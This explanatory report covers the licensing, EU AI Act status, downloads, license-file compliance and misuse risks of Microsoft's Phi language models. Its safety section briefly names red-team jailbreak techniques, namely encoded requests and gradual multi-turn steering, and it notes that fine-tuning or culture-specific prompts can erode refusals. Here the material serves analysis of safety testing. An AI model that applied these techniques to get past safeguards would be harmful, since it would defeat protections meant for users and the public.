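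OSI agrees with Wright that training data is not source code, but still wants developers to describe the data and publish their code. With the description and the code, another team could remove the private data and retrain the model on public data alone. OSI does not demand the data itself because the law often lets a company train on material it may not share. For example, privacy rules protect medical records, and copyright exceptions vary by country. OSI fears that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a niche.

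Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks OSI gave up too much. In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSIs Open Source AI Definition* (2024), he calls the OSAID "flawed" and argues that the training data is the source code, so the old software definition could apply to it. While OSI was drafting the definition, Mark Dingemanse, a language researcher who studies how open AI models are, argued that companies that release only weights should not get credit for openness, because weights are the hardest part of a model to understand.

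Julia Ferraioli and a team at Amazon Web Services proposed a stricter rule on datasets. Maffulli replied with the case of Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, a public dataset that later became unavailable. Under the stricter rule, Pythia could have lost its open source status even though the model had not changed.

How much the missing training data matters depends on what someone wants to do with Phi. A company can fine-tune the weights to sort its invoices and will rarely need the original training data. A researcher cannot reliably tell from the weights whether Phi-4 does well on a test because its training data included similar questions. Wright's argument is therefore strong on the freedom to modify the model but weak on the freedom to study it.

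OSI's best reason for letting developers withhold data is to protect private information, such as patient records. That reason also fits Phi poorly, because privacy can hardly explain why Microsoft has published none of the synthetic training exercises written by GPT-4o. Microsoft may have contractual or commercial reasons to withhold them, and some derive from copyrighted pages.

### The European Union's exemption

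In the European Union, the meaning of "open source" also affects a company's legal duties. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but lifts some of them for models under a free and open-source license. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* identifies Articles 53(2) and 54(6) as the source of the exemption.

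An exempt provider does not have to keep technical documentation ready for regulators or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint an EU representative. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

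To qualify under the European Commission's guidelines, a license must let users obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, adapt it and redistribute it, according to LexBlog's summary. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and must not monetize the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The MIT License meets the license conditions. Microsoft charges for running Phi on Azure, but anyone can download the same weights for free, so the paid service probably does not disqualify the models.

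Meta's Llama license is harder to classify as open source than Phi's MIT license, because its user threshold and regional limit exclude some users and its acceptable use policy excludes some purposes.

The AI Act's open-source exemption does not require the provider to release training data or training code, so a Phi model can be open source under the Act without meeting the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

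### Which Phi models the Act covers

The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is indicative, so a model's abilities can still change whether it counts as general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

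As a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Phi-3-mini, this gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
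| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | Just above |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | Eight times as much |

Microsoft told the Stanford researchers that training Phi-2 took between 10^21 and 10^22 operations, which is well below the threshold. These rules probably impose no duties for Phi-3-mini, so it needs no exemption. Phi-4 does need the exemption, but its training would have to use about 12 times as much compute to reach the level for systemic risk.

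The estimates leave out the computation used to generate Phi's synthetic data. Under the AI Act's preamble, such computation counts toward a model's total when assessing systemic risk. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but if the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, generating Phi-4's 400 billion synthetic tokens would have taken about 8 × 10^22 operations. That would increase Phi-4's total by only a tenth. But if the Commission also counted this computation toward the lower threshold, a similar addition would put Phi-3-mini over it.

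A company that fine-tunes Phi-4 can become a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, CADE reports. That threshold is nearly 3 × 10^23 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### Deadlines and Microsoft's data summary

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The 2027 deadline applies to Phi-4, Phi-4-mini and the reasoning models of 2025. It is less clear whether it applies to Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which Microsoft released in March 2026 but built from an older model. Aion Instruct, released in November 2026, gets no extra time, but with 2.3 billion parameters it would cross the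 10^23 threshold only if Microsoft trained it on more than about 7 trillion tokens.

The guidelines date from July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the date of guidelines on the same subject, which could be a misprint or the date of a revision by the Commission. So far the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

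Microsoft has already published a data summary for Phi-4, in a file on the model's Hugging Face page that closely follows the EU's template and was last updated in November 2025. In March 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave it 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness, the lowest score of any summary they had assessed up to then. In response to the template's question about whether the developer used public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." Synthetic data made up much of Phi-4's training text, but in the section on it Microsoft confirmed only that it used some. The researchers were not certain that Microsoft meant the file as its official summary, and the company has until August 2027 to improve it.

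## Commercial reuse and the spread of the models after release

Hugging Face shows on each model's page how many times people and programs downloaded its files in the previous month. Phi-4's page showed 760,936 downloads on 20 July 2026, and Phi-4-mini's showed 500,294 on 21 August. Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct still had 475,938 on 6 September, more than two years after Phi-3-mini's release. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft built from Phi-4, had only 27,743 on 7 September.

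Other small models have far more downloads. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes the Qwen models, and the page for one about the size of Phi-4-mini showed 10.5 million downloads in June. The figures for Llama are less reliable because they come from two pages that appear to repeat Hugging Face's counts. *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* (2026) is on a personal website, and *Llama 3.2 Models* is an undated list from the hosting company Featherless AI.

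| Model | Parameters | License | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | MIT | 760,936 | 20 July 2026 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | MIT | 500,294 | 21 August 2026 |
| Phi-3-mini (short-text version) | 3.8 billion | MIT | 475,938 | 6 September 2026 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Apache 2.0 | 10,498,847 | 14 June 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 9,964,625 | 31 January 2026 |
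| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 3 billion | Llama 3.2 | About 1.9 million | Undated |

These counts don't measure users. An automated system may fetch the same files every time it restarts, and the counts leave out copies that people get from Ollama, Azure or another user's page. Still, the twentyfold gap between Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini is probably too large for these distortions to explain.

The MIT License has not made Phi the most popular choice. Llama 3.2 3B has stricter terms but seems to have had nearly four times as many downloads as Phi-4-mini. Developers probably care more about a model's quality and the languages it supports than about the difference between two licenses that both let them sell products built on the model.

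Downloads of whole model families follow the same order. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, and cited Hugging Face's 2026 totals of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

Hugging Face also counts derived models, which other people make from a family's weights. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Qwen had more than 113,000 derived models by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 figures of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, and puts Qwen at 4.7 times Llama, which would give Llama about 32,000. There is no reliable total for Phi, but Phi-4-mini's page lists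 100 apps on Hugging Face that use the model.

### Compressed copies and commercial hosts

Many people run compressed versions of the Phi models instead of the original files Microsoft uploaded. Phi-4-mini takes up 7.69 gigabytes in Microsoft's file list on Hugging Face, or about two bytes for each of its 3.8 billion weights. Compression stores each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the model shrinks to about 2 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Microsoft also publishes compressed versions of Phi-3-mini for ordinary processors and phones.

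Outside developers have made the model even easier to run. The llamafile project packed Phi-3-mini and the software that runs it into one file for Windows, macOS and Linux, available on the Hugging Face page *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*. The uncompressed version needs about 32 gigabytes of memory.

Each copy on Hugging Face has its own page, and the person who uploads it chooses the license label. When Microsoft switched Phi-2 to the MIT License in January 2024, a popular compressed copy kept the old research label. In *Change the license to MIT!*, the user manjunathshiva asked for a correction, and two others backed the request. The old label did not affect the permission Microsoft had given for the same weights, but a company that checked only the copy's page would have concluded it could not use Phi-2 in a product.

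Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 171 license discussions about models on Hugging Face for *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* and found that half of the issues were still unresolved after two years.

Commercial hosts have also republished Phi. Replicate, a company that runs models for paying customers, offered Phi-3-mini and had counted 95,300 runs by November 2024, according to Replicate's *phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*. NVIDIA distributes Phi-4 through its catalog and describes it as ready for commercial use. The NVIDIA Open Model License governs its use there, and NVIDIA lists the MIT License only as "additional information".

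The MIT License allows this as long as NVIDIA keeps the notice. Customers who get Phi-4 from NVIDIA's catalog have a second license to read, but those who prefer the MIT terms alone can download the model from Microsoft.

### The audit of license files

In February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues reported in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that most models with a permissive label lack the documents that the license requires. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept those with at least one "like", added the models they were derived from, and then kept only models that named a training dataset, directly or through an ancestor. They then searched GitHub for programs that load these models, which let them trace chains from a dataset through a model to an application.

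The license check covered only chains in which every dataset, model and application carried an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label (BSD is another short permissive license). A software tool then searched each one for a copyright notice and at least 90% of the license text.

| Type | Number checked | With both license text and notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

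One of Microsoft's 58 models and datasets in the sample passed, and none of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of GitHub and Hugging Face explains much of the gap between models and applications. Programmers on GitHub expect a license file in every project, whereas Hugging Face lets uploaders pick a license as a label on the description page.

Microsoft's poor score is weak evidence about Phi, which was probably not in the sample. Neither Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* nor the page for Phi-4-reasoning names a training dataset in the metadata that the researchers used to select models. Microsoft Research's file list also shows a license file for Phi-4, and Phi-4-mini has a license file and a separate notice file.

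The audit also covers only models that name a training dataset, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and the rest may be better or worse documented. The researchers searched for files by name, so they missed some license texts in unusual places. In a check of 1,089 projects, their method found at least some of the license information in 93.6%, so the missed texts cannot explain why nearly all the models failed.

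Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the license text, the permission becomes ambiguous and ordinary copyright may apply, which would leave a business with no right to use the model. This overstates the risk when the label comes from the model's maker, who would struggle to sue someone for relying on it. The risk is greater when someone else uploaded the copy, because their label doesn't prove that the owner agreed to the license.

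A business that sells software containing Phi can meet the MIT license's notice requirement by including a copy of the license file from Microsoft's page, even if it got the weights elsewhere. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the court treated conditions like this one as enforceable under copyright law, though that helps Microsoft only if copyright protects the weights. A lawsuit over a missing license file is unlikely, but a large customer or a potential buyer of the business may well ask for proof that it has the rights to everything it sells, and the license file is the easiest proof to give for Phi.

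Application developers also usually omit the model's copyright notice. Even where a model had complete documents, only 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application preserved it.

Wang and colleagues report a license conflict in 52% of the chains they studied, but they define conflict broadly. They count some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts because the two licenses differ on patents and attribution, although companies routinely use them together.

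### Phi among other permissive releases

Microsoft's choice of license is common among leading open-weight models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They counted 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. In all, 61.4% had a permissive license, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy mentioned on the model's page.

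Other developers released models under permissive licenses before Microsoft changed Phi-2's license. The table of major releases in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, under Apache 2.0 in May 2023 and the French company Mistral's first model under the same license that September. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 under custom terms with use restrictions and later moved close to MIT terms. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. There is no evidence that DeepSeek or OpenAI was following Microsoft, and the popularity of DeepSeek and Qwen gave American companies a more obvious reason to loosen their terms.

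A model released under the MIT License may also be subject to another license. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other companies' open models on the outputs of its own model. Chae and colleagues point out that these carry the MIT License but remain subject to the license of the original model. A business that uses one built on Llama must still follow Meta's terms. This problem does not arise with Microsoft's own Phi releases, because Microsoft trained the main Phi models from scratch.

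### What publication causes and what the license adds

Microsoft cannot recall a Phi model, because copies on other companies' servers and users' own machines would still work even if it deleted every Phi page. When customers use Phi on Azure, Microsoft can watch for abuse, suspend accounts and correct a fault for all of them at once, as a company that keeps its weights private can for all its users. But it cannot see what anyone does with a downloaded copy. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, sometimes without intending to.

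All of this follows from publishing the weights and would also be true under Llama's license. Weights can spread even without permission, as unofficial copies of Phi-4 did in December 2024.

The license mainly affects people who care about permission. NVIDIA and Replicate would probably not have offered Phi under a non-commercial license, and few companies would have built products on it. The MIT License thus attracts reputable distributors and makes Phi easier to find, which helps careless and malicious users as well as honest ones. It also does not prohibit misuse, so Microsoft has no contractual grounds to object when someone uses Phi to write fraudulent emails, even though this breaks the law against fraud.

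### Whether use restrictions restrain misuse

A use policy like Meta's would give Microsoft grounds to object to some uses of Phi, but the best-known case suggests such a policy is hard to enforce. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta, whose policy bans military use, said the use was unauthorized but had no practical way to stop it.

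Meta's policy did not restrain these researchers, who had little reason to fear an American company's lawyers. The policy may still deter others, but its failures are much easier to see than its successes because a company that reads it and drops a forbidden project leaves no public trace.

Use restrictions may work better on lawful businesses. Foster calls open licenses weak as contracts because a maker can enforce them only after someone breaks them. But Foster argues that they still give the maker some control over companies that build on its model. These companies have reputations and assets to lose. A breach also gives the maker a reason to ask a host to remove a model, and Microsoft would lack that reason with Phi.

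These powers matter only if the licensor uses them. Meta's rule that model names must begin with "Llama" is easy to check, but Featherless AI lists Schematron-3B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B among its Llama 3.2 models. Their developers may have separate permission, but it seems more likely that Meta doesn't consider such breaches worth pursuing. The same list includes a model with "Uncensored" in its name, which suggests that its developer tried to remove Llama's refusals.

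Chae and colleagues want developers to replace standard open source licenses with ones that include a use policy, because MIT and Apache 2.0 do not allow restrictions on use. They also acknowledge that makers of open weights often cannot monitor what users do. This would still be true under the new licenses. A use policy for Phi would probably have deterred a few companies from questionable projects, but it would have created more legal work for all the others and done little to prevent deliberate abuse.

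### Microsoft's safety tests

Since Microsoft cannot control Phi after release, it has to address dangerous behavior beforehand. It trained Phi-4 to refuse harmful requests, then gave the model to its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses. According to Microsoft Research, the team imitated both ordinary users and attackers. As attackers, they used techniques such as encoding requests and gradually leading the model toward a forbidden answer over a long conversation.

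Microsoft tested Phi-4-mini in eight languages for hate speech and bias, violent crime, specialized advice and election information. The model resisted common attempts to get around its safety training, but prompts that drew on a particular culture could still produce harmful content. Long conversations may also weaken its resistance.

Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses. But its list of harms for Phi-4-mini leaves out hacking and chemical and biological weapons, the harms that people worried about open weights usually fear most. Microsoft also tested the model only as released, so the results cannot show how it behaves after someone else fine-tunes it.

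### How much risk Phi adds

The case for releasing small models rests partly on what other models people can download. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Phi-4 Mini* listed the model at 0% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and 11% on SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research. The best scores were 36% and 68%. An open-weight DeepSeek model from January 2025 scored 1% and 38%. Anyone who wants help with difficult science and has the hardware for a larger model would do better with DeepSeek's.

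The larger Phi-4 was more impressive when it came out. In Microsoft Research's own comparison, it scored 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Llama and Qwen models about five times its size scored 49%. It was poor at recalling facts, scoring 3% on SimpleQA against 39.4% for GPT-4o. For a short time, Phi-4 probably added to what a person could do on a home computer, but little of that advantage remains because DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published their own small reasoning models.

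A model that scores poorly in physics can still be used to cause harm. Spam and fraud require fluent text more than scientific knowledge, and even Phi-4-mini writes fluently. A small model also runs offline on an ordinary device, where no company can refuse a request or notice a pattern of abuse. But Qwen3-4B can be run offline just as privately, so people would still have that option if Microsoft withdrew Phi.

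Phi-4-mini adds very little risk today because other small models are already available. But every maker of a small model can make the same argument, so it justifies one more release much better than it justifies releasing small models in general.

US policy allows such releases. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their release. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law against publishing open weights. California requires developers to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues note that its law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 125 times the estimate for Phi-4.
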